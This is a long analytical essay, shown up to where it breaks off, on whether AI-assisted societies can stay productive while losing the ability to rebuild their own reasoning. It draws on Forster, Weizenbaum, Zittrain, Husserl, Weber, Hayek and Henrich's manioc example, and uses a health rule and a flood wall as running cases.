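# Can a society stay productive while losing the ability to rebuild its own reasoning?

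## The claim and where it came from

Several writers on technology hold that a society can produce reports, policies and computer code faster and faster while fewer of its members understand the reasons behind them, until nobody could work those reasons out again. Suppose a city health office requires the owner of any building that has stood empty for more than seven days to run every tap for five minutes before people move back in. The rule is sound, because bacteria multiply in standing water as the disinfectant in it decays, and running the taps clears the pipes. The official who issued it asked an AI system for a draft, compared it with the rules of two other cities, found that it read well and sent it out the same afternoon. Then a hotel asks whether it may wait fourteen days if it keeps its water colder. No one in the office can answer, because no one knows why the rule says seven days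 or which facts about pipes and bacteria the number depends on.

The official could ask the AI system again or call a microbiologist. Much of the dispute is about whether those two options will remain available.

### Six premises

The claim is that a society can be highly productive and optimised while it loses the capacity to rebuild its own reasoning from first principles. "Productive" means producing much per hour or per dollar, and "optimised" means scoring well on the society's own measures. The capacity to rebuild reasoning is the ability of a person or group to work out again, from accepted starting points, why a practice or output is right, without relying on whoever or whatever produced it. These starting points, or first principles, are measured facts, established laws and stated aims. For the health office, they would include the growth rate of bacteria at a given temperature and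 the aim of keeping guests out of hospital. A hollowing-out is a fall in this capacity while output holds steady or rises.

The claim breaks into six premises:

1. People and machines can produce output without anyone understanding the reasons for it.
2. People who leave reasoning to machines lose the capacity to rebuild it, or never acquire it.
3. Nobody elsewhere in society makes good the loss.
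4. Ordinary measures of output do not show it.
5. People cannot rebuild the capacity quickly when they need it.
6. Machines do not keep the reasoning adequately on people's behalf.

The weakest conclusion is that such a society is possible. Premises 1 to 3 only have to describe things that can happen together. The word "optimised" makes premise 4 necessary too, because a society that tested its officials on the reasons for their rules, and counted the marks, would see one of its own scores fall. Premise 6 is not needed yet, because the definition concerns what people can do without the machine, though someone who counts the machines as part of the society will object and want premise 6 argued before granting anything. The possibility claim therefore needs fairly little support, and premise 1 alone needs even less, since people have always used things that work for reasons they do not know.

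The claim that a hollowing-out is actually happening is much larger, because premises 2 and 3 must then be true of particular countries and years, and on a large scale. Premise 2 covers both deskilling, in which people lose a skill through lack of use, and never learning the skill at all. The economist Paul Krugman is worried about the second. In *What Will AI Do To Our Minds?*, Krugman (2026) argues that students who let an AI system answer for them will not learn to reason through evidence to a conclusion, and will be stuck wherever the system has no answer or a misleading one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies, arguing that organisations that replace workers with AI get the savings at once, while good figures hide the erosion of the skills the work depends on. Fewer junior posts then mean that fewer people become experts, which is a reason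 to think premise 3 might hold too.

Premise 4 makes the claim hard to settle. If the loss cannot show up in output figures, good figures are not evidence for or against the claim, and it is a mistake to read each good year as further proof that the loss is hidden. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from what people can do once the machine is off.

The strongest conclusion, that the loss is dangerous, also needs premises 5 and 6. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes the danger in software organisations, where a gap opens between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain. The gap does little harm until the system fails in a new way and the repair requires reasoning that nobody available can do. The organisation's routine instruments give no warning. But the gap would be little more than a nuisance if the maintainers could recover the missing understanding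 in an afternoon, or if an AI system could diagnose the fault and show its grounds in a form they could check.

Premises 2 and 6 are also in tension. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable machine answers take away people's incentive to understand, and that the machines pass on information without having the grounds for it, which somebody established earlier. Greater reliability seems to strengthen the first half of this argument, but also to reduce what people would lose by depending on the machines. The dangerous version of the claim therefore requires machines that are good enough in routine cases for people to stop reasoning, but not good enough in the unusual cases where the reasons matter.

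*Cognitive Debt* (2026) turns this mixture into a formal model. It defines "cognitive debt" as the reasoning that individuals skip now and will have to make up later. People in the model take on this debt rationally, because the consequences come later and fall partly on others. Losses in a crisis grow faster than the debt does. The model treats mental skill as a single quantity and leaves out the possibility that AI teaches people anything. It shows that the premises are consistent, but the paper says it is still an open question whether the effect is large in practice.

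### What the machines do

Most recent versions of the claim concern large language models, which are AI systems that answer questions and write prose and code. Developers train a model on a very large body of text by having it predict the next fragment of a passage, then adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to bring the prediction closer to the actual text. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass some check, such as code that runs. The finished model writes its answer one fragment at a time. What it has learned is stored in its internal numbers, which engineers can't simply read as a list of rules.

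An AI agent is such a model using tools over many steps. To fix a bug in a program, it may search the files, change some lines, run the program, read the error message and try again before a person looks at any of it.

The important fact for the six premises is that an output can be good even if the person who asked for it doesn't understand it. The official got a sound rule without knowing any microbiology. Language models also give reasons as readily as answers. If the official had asked why it was seven days, he would have received a fluent explanation, but he would have needed some microbiology to tell whether it was right.

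### From Forster to O'Sullivan

E. M. Forster described nearly all of this worry in a 1909 short story, *The Machine Stops*, long before these systems existed. In the story, people live in separate underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole. The people who once did left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, are promised a repair, and after a while hear the fault as part of the melody. They also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. They panic only when their beds fail to appear, and the Committee then admits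 that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Late in the decline, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study how the central power station in France works.

Forster adds two ideas that later writers keep returning to. A complete set of written directions does not preserve understanding if nobody can put the parts together, and the means of repair may depend on the knowledge that has been lost. The story is not evidence that real societies behave this way, because Forster invented the machine's failure. Its treatment of premise 4 is also odder than the usual one, because people can hear the faults clearly but stop counting them as faults.

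In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset argued that the success of experimental science had brought about this condition. Its methods had become so dependable that a researcher of ordinary gifts could apply them almost mechanically and get plenty of results without a firm idea of what the methods meant or rested on. Such a specialist knows one small area very well and little else. Ortega thought that a science must from time to time reconstruct itself, that this takes people who can survey the whole, and that specialisation makes the task harder each time. He therefore attributed the problem to the division of cognitive labour, in which different people hold different pieces of knowledge and rely on one another for the rest, rather than to machines. But in the five years before the book appeared, specialists had carried out one of the most thorough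 reconstructions in the history of physics by developing quantum mechanics.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the argument to software. His best-known statement of it is the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but much of the reasoning appears in his earlier article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). The article contrasts programs that rest on an explicit theory with programs that do not. Programming errors aside, a user who disputed an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was disputing a specific mathematical theory. The systems that selected targets in Vietnam had no such theory. Teams had combined techniques over years until the systems worked, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems went into use. Officials then made decisions by rules that "no one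 knows explicitly". No one could safely change the rules either, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands will very likely stop it working.

Abandoning such a system is no easier. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book, in a passage Nicholas Carr quoted on Edge, that a computer can become so entangled with the vital parts of a structure that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". His account gives premise 5 a mechanism that Forster's story lacks. Staff leave, the patchwork grows, and everything else comes to depend on it.

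In the 1972 article, Weizenbaum also argued that people continuously regenerate knowledge rather than merely hand it down, because they die. Each generation has to learn afresh and drops some of what it receives. A computer system that can grow but that nobody can modify or give up ends this filtering. This is an argument about what could happen. Weizenbaum named a few military and operating systems but did not try to count how many others had passed the point of no return.

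The internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain brought the word "debt" into the discussion in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), using it for what people take on when they accept answers without looking for the theory behind them. His model is drug development. According to its leaflet, the wakefulness drug modafinil works by an unknown mechanism. Aspirin dates from 1897, and by Zittrain's reckoning its mechanism was explained in 1995, so that debt lasted 98 years. Machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data by itself, extends this practice of finding answers first and explanations later to almost any field.

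Zittrain does not object to such debt in itself. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He gives three reasons for concern: nobody can predict how an unexplained system will handle an unusual case, such systems will interact, and money may draw researchers towards answers and away from theory. His example of interaction is a used biology book on Amazon. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The cheaper copy passed $1.7 million. Neither seller's rule was foolish on its own. The example also shows, though Zittrain does not say so, that the reasoning is easy to rebuild when the rules are this simple. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both rules with simple arithmetic after watching the prices for some days.

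Another of Zittrain's cases is evidence against Weizenbaum's idea that such systems are immune to change. Banks still process trillions of dollars with software in COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. But the Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its old system, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. So an institution can sometimes pay to replace such a system, and premise 5 then depends on how much money and time the replacement takes.

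Intellectual debt is not yet hollowing-out. In 1900 nobody understood how aspirin worked, so no understanding had been lost. Zittrain's third concern links the two, because if academics stop looking for theories, they may also lose the ability to find them. His account is dated in one respect, since he was writing about systems that generally could not explain their answers in terms a person could follow, and language models now offer explanations at any length.

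In *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (December 2026), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, applies the idea of intellectual debt to ordinary writing. He goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping hasty code to borrowing money. In Cunningham's comparison, programmers owed understanding and repaid the debt by working what they had learned back into the code. O'Sullivan argues that institutions that later took on intellectual debt did so deliberately, because someone had to acquire a system, fit it into the work and decide what to ask it. Now anyone who has something to write can take on the debt without noticing.

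O'Sullivan's main addition concerns premise 4. A culture treats certain objects, such as a student's essay or an analyst's report, as signs of understanding, and he asks what happens when those objects no longer imply that anybody understood anything. The inference was never very safe, because students copied and ministers signed what others had drafted long before 2022. His point has to be that such cases are becoming normal, and his evidence for that is weaker than his argument. He cites a survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute in which almost all students use generative AI to help with assessed work, but a student can use a model and still understand the essay.

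He has a stronger case about what writing does for the writer, which is partly to show people what they do not know. Weizenbaum described this in his 1976 book, in a passage quoted by a blogger, Natalie. A writer gets as far as the word "because," stops, and discovers that he does not know why. The official who sent out the seven-day rule never had to write down the reason for it, so he did not discover that he could not give one.

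## What it means to be able to rebuild a piece of reasoning

A town has a flood wall 4.2 metres high. Its engineers took the level the river has a 1% chance of reaching in any one year, which was 3.6 metres, and added a safety margin of 0.6 metres. Later that level rises to 3.9 metres, perhaps because towns upstream have paved over fields that used to soak up rain. Someone who knows how the height was chosen can add 0.6 to 3.9 and get 4.5 metres. If he knew only the number 4.2, he couldn't tell what to change, and he might even decide the wall was still high enough because 4.2 is more than 3.9. The health official with his seven-day rule is in the same position.

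A person who knows both figures, 3.6 and 4.2, still needs to know what the margin between them is for. The figures fit a fixed margin of 0.6 metres, but they also fit a rule that adds one-sixth to the flood level, which would now give 4.55 metres. A margin for waves and the slow sinking of the ground probably stays the same when the flood level rises, but a margin for uncertainty about the flood level itself may have to grow. The answer of 4.5 metres therefore assumes that what the 0.6 metres covers has not changed.

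### Five questions

Whether anyone meets the definition of the capacity to rebuild reasoning depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who must have it?
2. From which starting points?
3. With which tools?
4. In how much time?
5. To what standard?

A complete claim about the flood wall would answer all five questions. For example, one engineer at the river authority, given the river records and the 1% target, with a spreadsheet and a textbook, can within a week derive the wall's height, adjust it for a changed river and find a mistake in someone else's derivation. The same claim could be false of the mayor, or of the engineer without the river records. Two people who disagree about whether a society has lost its reasoning may simply have answered the five questions differently.

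Whether a society can rebuild a piece of reasoning depends heavily on how long it has to do so. With no time limit, hardly any society could ever lose the ability, because its descendants might rediscover everything in a thousand years, while a limit of one minute would mean that hardly any society ever had it. A sensible limit depends on when the reasoning is needed. The hotel is meant to open this month, and the river may flood next winter.

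It is harder to say which tools a person may use when rebuilding a piece of reasoning. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) gives calculating with logarithm tables as an example of a task that has become unnecessary. Most people can no longer do it, but no reasoning has been lost, because an engineer with a calculator still decides what to multiply and why. The definition excludes only the producer of the output. If an AI system designed the wall, asking the same system why the wall is 4.2 metres high does not count as rebuilding, but using it for the arithmetic in a derivation that the engineer has laid out herself does. It is less clear whether this counts when the system also suggests the steps.

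Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, would probably object to testing the engineer without the AI system. They argue that people should treat AI as part of the user's own thinking, and that designers should treat human and machine as one unit. On that view, such a test is like testing a surveyor without his instruments. But they also warn of a "hollowed mind", a person who looks productive while losing the independent judgement needed to govern the tools. Testing the engineer only together with the system could not reveal that loss.

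Getting 4.2 again is weak evidence that someone can rebuild the reasoning, because a person who already knows the answer can work backwards to it. Getting 4.5 for the changed river is better evidence. Someone who can also say when the method should not be used, for instance because the river records are too short, meets a higher standard.

### Why one level down is usually enough

Nobody starts from bare axioms. The engineer takes the figure of 3.6 metres from a hydrologist, who got it by fitting a curve to the highest water level recorded each year. The curve rests on probability theory, whose axioms the hydrologist may not have looked at since university. Neither of them is wrong to rely on earlier work in this way.

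The philosopher Edmund Husserl argued that modern geometry would be impossible if geometers had to go back through every earlier proof each time they returned to work after a rest. They would spend their energy re-establishing old results and have none left for new ones ("The Origin of Geometry", a 1936 manuscript printed in Jacques Derrida's *Husserl's Origin of Geometry*).

It is therefore useful to define rebuilding as going one level down from the present practice. The engineer can derive the height of the wall from the flood level, the margin and the accepted risk. The hydrologist can derive the flood level from the river records and the assumption that coming years will resemble past ones. This division is possible in theory because of a principle Husserl states, that if people can see for themselves that the premises hold, they can also see that the consequences hold, however long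 the chain. He adds that the principle doesn't account for the limits of individuals and even of whole societies, which can't go through centuries of reasoning as a single act.

People need to be able to rebuild at least one level of the reasoning, and more if the change reaches deeper. A new flood level requires only an addition. But if the old records no longer describe the river, the new figure of 3.9 metres is also in doubt, and a town with an engineer but no hydrologist can't work out whether to trust it.

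### Results without insight

Husserl also thought that geometers had lost something essential, and he described how this happens. Someone sees that a geometrical result must hold. The insight fades, but he can recall it and find the same result again, and he can explain it to others, who go through the steps and see it too. Writing then preserves the result when nobody is thinking about it, and after its discoverers have died. Husserl calls such a written result "sedimented". A reader "reactivates" it by going through the thinking again and seeing for himself that the result holds.

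But a reader can skip that work. He can accept a theorem as people accept a newspaper report and make it his own opinion, which Husserl admits is common. He can even deduce new theorems from the old ones with complete rigour, without insight into what the basic concepts mean. Husserl thought schools taught geometry this way. Pupils learned to handle ready-made concepts by strict rules, and looked at drawn figures instead of going through the thinking that leads from round things to an exact circle. People valued these methods because they were enormously useful, so hardly anyone felt the loss of insight. Husserl believed this was the condition of the whole modern age.

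In *Interpreting the concept of sedimentation in Husserl's Origin of Geometry*, Blomberg explains that Husserl thought a tradition without stable language would constantly have to begin again, but also that putting a tradition's meaning into fixed words does harm.

Husserl's point about usefulness is an early form of premise 4, since success keeps people from noticing what they no longer understand. But his evidence for it is thin, and his standard for rebuilding is extremely demanding. He does not accept even axioms as starting points, because they are already products of earlier thinking. In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert rebuilt Euclid's geometry from a new list of axioms, which by most standards showed that he could rebuild its reasoning. It did not meet Husserl's standard, because Hilbert's deductions do not depend on what anyone pictures when thinking of a point or a line. If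 the mathematicians of the 1930s, who easily pass the one-level-down test, count as having lost their reasoning, the standard is too high to distinguish a society that can rebuild its reasoning from one that cannot.

Husserl's passing distinction between descriptive science and geometry is more useful here. A person can usually check each statement in a descriptive science separately by looking, but nobody can check a late theorem in geometry without the earlier results it rests on. The tap rule is closer to descriptive science. A technician could sample the water in an idle pipe after seven days and after fourteen, count the bacteria, and answer much of the hotel's question without knowing how the rule came about. Reasoning that depends on a long chain of earlier results is presumably easier to lose and slower to rebuild.

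### The tram passenger

Most people have never had the insight that Husserl found lacking in geometers. In *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) pointed out that a tram passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the tram in motion, and does not need to know, because he can count on it to behave as usual. Weber thought that people in the societies he called "savage" knew far more about their own tools. People in a scientific society therefore do not necessarily know more about the conditions of their own lives, but they know or believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time".

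The belief that one could find out how something works can be false, as another of Weber's examples suggests. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer to the question of how money buys things, sometimes more and sometimes less. A passenger who asked several engineers about trams would have heard much the same answer from each, whereas someone who asked about money would have found plenty of experts but no shared answer. The hollowing-out claim is that more and more of life is moving away from the tram case towards something worse than the money case, in which there is no expert to find. People might still believe that they could find out, because they rarely try.

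Weber also supports the opposing view. He considered general ignorance of how things work normal in an advanced society, and not a sign that anything had gone wrong. But he expected specialists to do the drudgery in their own field. A sociologist, he said, should be willing to do tens of thousands of trivial computations, for months if necessary, and cannot hand the whole task to "mechanical assistants" without consequences. The researcher needs ideas about where the computation is going and what each result means as it emerges. This is an experienced researcher's opinion, unsupported by experiment.

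### Starting points that nobody can calculate

The 1% target for the wall is a different kind of starting point from the river records. If the yearly risk of the river rising above 3.6 metres stays at 1%, and one year's flood has no bearing on the next, the chance that it stays below that level for 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance that it exceeds 3.6 metres at least once, and on that day the town depends on its margin. To hold the 30-year chance to 10%, the town would have to plan for a level with a yearly probability of about 0.35%, which would require a higher wall.

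Both towns did the arithmetic correctly, but one accepted more risk in return for a cheaper wall, and it could not have derived that choice from a calculation. Weber argued more generally that people can learn from natural science how to master life technically, but not whether they should want to. His example was medicine, which rests on the assumption that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering but cannot prove it.

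Suppose the council's papers have disappeared and only the wall is left. An engineer can show that a height of 4.2 metres would be right for a 1% risk and a margin of 0.6 metres, but other combinations would give the same height, so she cannot deduce which risk the original council meant to accept. She can still ask the present council how much risk it will accept and work out a height from the answer. That is enough, because being able to rebuild the reasoning requires a good reason for the practice, which need not be the one its founders had.

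### What a person who understands can do

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills gives an account of understanding that a tester could use as a standard. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she argues that understanding why something is so takes more than a true belief about the reason. A well-known example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard shows the difference. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, or at least can give the right answer, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

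On Hills's account, a person who understands has a set of abilities that the boy lacks. In the case of the wall, she can follow another person's explanation of the height and give one in her own words. She can infer the height from the flood level and the margin, and when told the height, she can give the right reason for it. She can also do both in similar cases, such as a wall on another river. The official at the health office might manage to repeat an explanation of the seven-day rule, but he cannot handle the hotel's question about colder water, which is a similar case.

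Some philosophers reply that these abilities simply result from knowing more about causes, so understanding is a form of knowledge. The dispute matters little here, because both sides can agree that an electrician can do things the boy can't.

Hills describes somebody who already has the reason in mind, but a person can be able to rebuild a reason without having it in mind. An engineer who has forgotten why a wall is 4.2 metres high, but could work it out in a few days, has this ability even though she does not understand the height today. She would fail a quiz given without notice, so such a quiz would be a poor measure of the ability.

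### Knowing, building and keeping records

Hills's abilities make it easier to separate the capacity to rebuild reasoning from several things that usually accompany it. The easiest to separate is knowing that something is true. If the official copied his rule from reliable sources, he may well know that seven days is safe. He took this on trust, as people do with most of what they know. That is enough for him to apply the rule, but not to work out whether fourteen days is safe.

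Practical skill can also exist without the reasons. A builder may put up a sound 4.2-metre wall without knowing why it isn't 4.5 metres, while the hydrologist who could tell him has never mixed concrete. In some trades, such as weapons and shipbuilding, restarting production requires both the reasons and tacit knowledge, the know-how that its holders cannot fully write down. A society that keeps its hydrologists but loses its builders has a serious problem, but a different one from losing the ability to rebuild its reasoning.

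Records, the most tempting substitute for the ability to rebuild reasoning, help only people who know how to interpret them. If the town's archive contains a sheet reading "1% level 3.6 m, margin 0.6 m", a trained engineer can recover the reasoning in minutes, but the sheet won't help someone who does not know what a 1% level is. Forster's Machine also came with complete directions, and these did not ensure that anyone understood it as a whole. In terms of the five questions, good records supply starting points and cut the time needed, but they do not determine who can use them.

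### Who can answer for the work

Yao has a related worry with a different object. He calls it "capacity dissolution", by which he means that the work still gets done while the people and institutions that vouch for it or depend on it become less able to explain, challenge or repair it, so that nobody can properly answer for it. His argument begins with a generous assumption. He imagines an AI system that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set the goal, but that has no authority to choose goals or take responsibility. He then asks what people would still need to learn, and names five capacities:

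- End-setting is the ability to state and revise the goals that a system serves. For the flood wall, that includes the 1% risk.
- Reason-giving connects an output to considerations that the people concerned can inspect and test.
- Contestability means that a family living behind the wall can challenge its assumptions and obtain a remedy.
- Refusal and revision, which Yao counts as one capacity, let people stop using a system and rebuild the practice without it.
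- Participation keeps people involved in shared work, such as public hearings and case conferences, where they learn to judge.

Some of this overlaps with the capacity to rebuild, especially reason-giving and the revision half of the fourth item, but a society can have one without the other. Yao says that capacity dissolution can arise while specialists retain the relevant skill, the system performs well and a formal route of appeal exists. If the town's engineer can derive the new height in an hour, but no resident can get her or anyone else to explain or reconsider it, the town has kept its capacity to rebuild but has severe capacity dissolution. A neighbouring town might have accountability of a sort, with an official who holds hearings, takes complaints seriously and resigns when the wall fails, even though nobody there could derive the height of a new one.

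Yao makes a normative argument and does not measure whether any of this is happening. His case for end-setting depends largely on his assumption of a flawless system, because he stipulates that the system may not choose the goals, and it follows almost immediately that people must. His case for reason-giving is less secure, because the system he imagines can explain how its output follows from the goal. He answers that an explanation has to enter a practice in which people can test it. That seems right, but he leaves open how much people must be able to work out for themselves.

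### When a group has the capacity and no member does

A town may have no single person who could rebuild the reasoning behind the height of its 4.2-metre flood wall. The hydrologist can derive the flood level but does not know what the margin above it is for. The structural engineer understands the margin but takes the flood level on trust. A council clerk knows that the members accepted a 1% risk after a long argument about cost. None of them could justify the height alone, but together they could probably do it in an afternoon, so the town still has the capacity to rebuild its reasoning. Most of this capacity in a modern society must be spread across people in the same way, and defenders of the division of cognitive labour are right that this is not a sign of decay.

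But rebuilding the reasoning takes more than having all the pieces. The three people have to know of one another, or be able to find one another in time, and at least one of them has to realize there is a question to ask. Their knowledge also has to overlap somewhat. Suppose the hydrologist's figure already includes an allowance for waves, and the engineer adds another in her margin. Both have worked carefully, but the wall will be higher than it needs to be, and only someone who knows a little about both jobs will notice.

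Yao calls the working arrangement a "usable chain of understanding". It requires someone who can connect an affected person's question to reasons and remedies, someone independent enough to challenge the system, and an affected person with the standing to start the process. He does not ask every citizen to master every technical operation. The chain fails when everyone assumes that somebody else still understands the work. From outside, such a group looks the same as a healthy one, because in both, each member truthfully says that the rest is not their job.

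A tester can therefore assess a group in the same way as a person. The tester presents the changed river, lets the members consult one another and any records they have, and checks whether they produce a justified answer in time.

### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people whether they understand something would be easier than testing them, but it does not work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, showed why in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they were given a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and rated their understanding once more.

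The ratings fell as the students went along. They had believed they understood the devices, and found out otherwise when they had to explain them. The effect was much stronger for this kind of knowledge than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest several causes. One is that people can often work out how a device functions while looking at it, and mistake this for having the explanation in their heads. Another is that people seldom have to explain such things, so they seldom discover that they can't.

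The experiments used students and mostly household objects, and an engineer may well be a better judge of her own calculations. The later, lower ratings are also self-reports. Still, the results are a strong reason not to trust surveys in which workers say they understand what an AI system has produced for them. The experiments also predate such systems by two decades, so a gap between felt and actual understanding in an office today can't be attributed to AI unless somebody has measured the same gap without AI.

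A fair test of the river authority would give its staff a week to deal with the changed river and a report that contains a mistake. They could use their textbooks and records but not the system that produced the original design. The examiners would need to question them in person, because people can now submit written explanations they could not have produced themselves. They would also need a case that the staff had not rehearsed, since anyone can memorise "3.6 plus 0.6". Failure would show only that these people could not do the work in a week with those tools. Before concluding that the town has lost the reasoning, the examiners would have to check whether someone absent from the test, such as the hydrologist, could still rebuild it.

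## How people succeed at things they do not understand

Hardly anyone could pass such a test on the things they depend on every day, and Weber's tram passenger does not need to. Some philosophers and economists go further and argue that societies become more productive largely by letting people rely on things without having to understand them.

### Why it can pay not to think

The best-known version of this argument comes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by extending the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He thought the usual advice in copybooks and speeches, to think about what you are doing, was exactly wrong. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for the decisive moment.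 His subject was notation. To multiply 38 by 47 on paper, a child multiplies 38 by 7 to get 266, multiplies 38 by 4 to get 152, writes the 152 one place further left, and adds the two rows to get 1,786. The second row moves left because the 4 stands for 40, but the child can forget this and still get the right answer. There is no equally easy routine for multiplying the same numbers in Roman numerals, XXXVIII and XLVII.

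This is good support for premise 1, that people can produce output without understanding the reasons for it. It is weaker support for broader claims, because an arithmetic teacher can still explain why the row moves left in long multiplication. Someone also has to be able to think a problem through at decisive moments.

The economist Friedrich Hayek quoted Whitehead's remark in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) and applied the idea to markets. Suppose a large tin mine floods and the price of tin rises. A manufacturer on another continent who has never heard of the mine then packs some of his fish in glass jars instead of tins. Hayek thought it very significant that the manufacturer does not need to know whether a source of tin has failed or somebody has found a new use for it, since he should use less either way. Tens of thousands of people adjust to the shortage, though perhaps only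 a handful know its cause. Hayek was arguing against central planning. Much of the relevant knowledge is local, such as whether this manufacturer's fish will keep in glass, and he argued that no planning office could collect it all in time.

The manufacturer can respond to the price of tin without understanding the tin market, but only because he understands his own trade. The price may not be enough for a larger decision. If he is considering a glassworks that will take fifteen years to pay for itself, he needs to know whether the tin shortage comes from a strike or from ore running out, and today's price could be the same in both cases.

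The philosopher John Hardwig defended the same kind of ignorance in matters of belief. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), he argues that if a layman has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something, then the layman has good reason to believe it too, even though he has none of the expert's evidence and might not understand it if he saw it. If he insists on working the question out alone, he will use worse evidence and reason less well, so it can be more rational for him not to think for himself. Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper on short-lived particles that had 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence or the knowledge belongs to the group.

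Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. The layman trusts a physicist, who trusts a colleague, who has looked at the pictures from the detector. If that colleague had no evidence either, the layman's belief would be hard to justify, however sensibly he had chosen his expert. Whitehead, Hayek and Hardwig all describe people who can manage without knowing a reason because somebody else knows it, so none of them shows that a whole society can manage without it.

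### Manioc

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the stronger claim in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that whole communities live by practices none of their members can explain, and often live better than they would by reasoning. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) retells some of his evidence, stories of European explorers, many of them young, strong and well educated, who starved in places where the local people found plenty to eat. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they lacked the Inuit techniques for hunting seals and could not work them out before the food ran out.

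Henrich's main example of causal opacity is manioc, also called cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. The bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan farmers in the north-west Amazon prefer these varieties, probably because they yield more, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the starch and fibre to stand for a few days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of their day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide fell at every stage until almost none remained.

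The chemistry of cassava is counterintuitive. *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* explains that the plant keeps its cyanide compounds apart from the enzymes that break them down. Grating presumably helps by bringing the two together, so that the cyanide escapes before anyone eats the root. A cook who boiled the roots whole to save time would disable the enzymes with the heat, and *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in them.

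Henrich's argument rests mostly on the last step, in which the food is left to stand for days. By the time this step begins, the bitterness has gone and nobody who ate the food would fall ill that week. The remaining cyanide causes goitre or nerve disease over years, and since the process works, hardly anyone has seen a case. So the Tukanoans could not have discovered the reason for waiting. Henrich thinks they wait because natural selection has favoured people who trust inherited customs more than their own judgement.

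In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin suggest that the Tukanoans wait because the bread tastes better. They wrote to Dufour, who confirmed that standing improves the fermentation and gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, and that people comment on how well a particular woman's bread turns out. On this account, the laborious early steps bring obvious benefits, and the last step takes only time. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste because they already made bread this way. They propose giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait to see which they prefer.

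Their objection weakens Henrich's case for blind faith, but it does not show that the Tukanoans know why the bread is safe. A baker who waits for the sour taste has her own reason to wait, but if someone gave her an ingredient that made the bread sour at once, she would stop waiting and the cyanide would stay in the bread.

Practices like this have failed when people moved them or their circumstances changed. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, says that hundreds of years of cyanide poisoning followed. Mexicans had long soaked maize in an alkaline solution, which frees a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from it. The European conquerors dropped this step, and according to Slate Star Codex, about three million Americans eventually fell ill from the deficiency and up to a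 hundred thousand died.

A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's essay adds a case from Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the district knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but no one had ever heard of anybody being poisoned. Then a harvest failed, the government paid record prices for processed cassava, and poor farmers sold all they had. They came home so hungry that they ate the roots straight from the field. Mercier replied that this poisoning sounded quick and obvious, the kind people can learn about for themselves. Still, these farmers had followed the rule without having seen what it protected them from, and they broke it in the first year that following it became very hard.

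### A tradition in a laboratory

It is hard to tell from such stories how much people understood, so Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi created a small tradition in a laboratory in Lille, where they could measure understanding. In their experiment, published in 2019, a wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that a player could set at any of twelve positions. The wheel goes faster if the weights are near the hub, because it is then easier to spin. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is off the axle in the right direction. The players were students who knew neither fact.

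The players formed 14 chains of five. Each player had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and saw the speed after every attempt. The next player in the chain then received the last two settings and their speeds. After playing, each player predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first.

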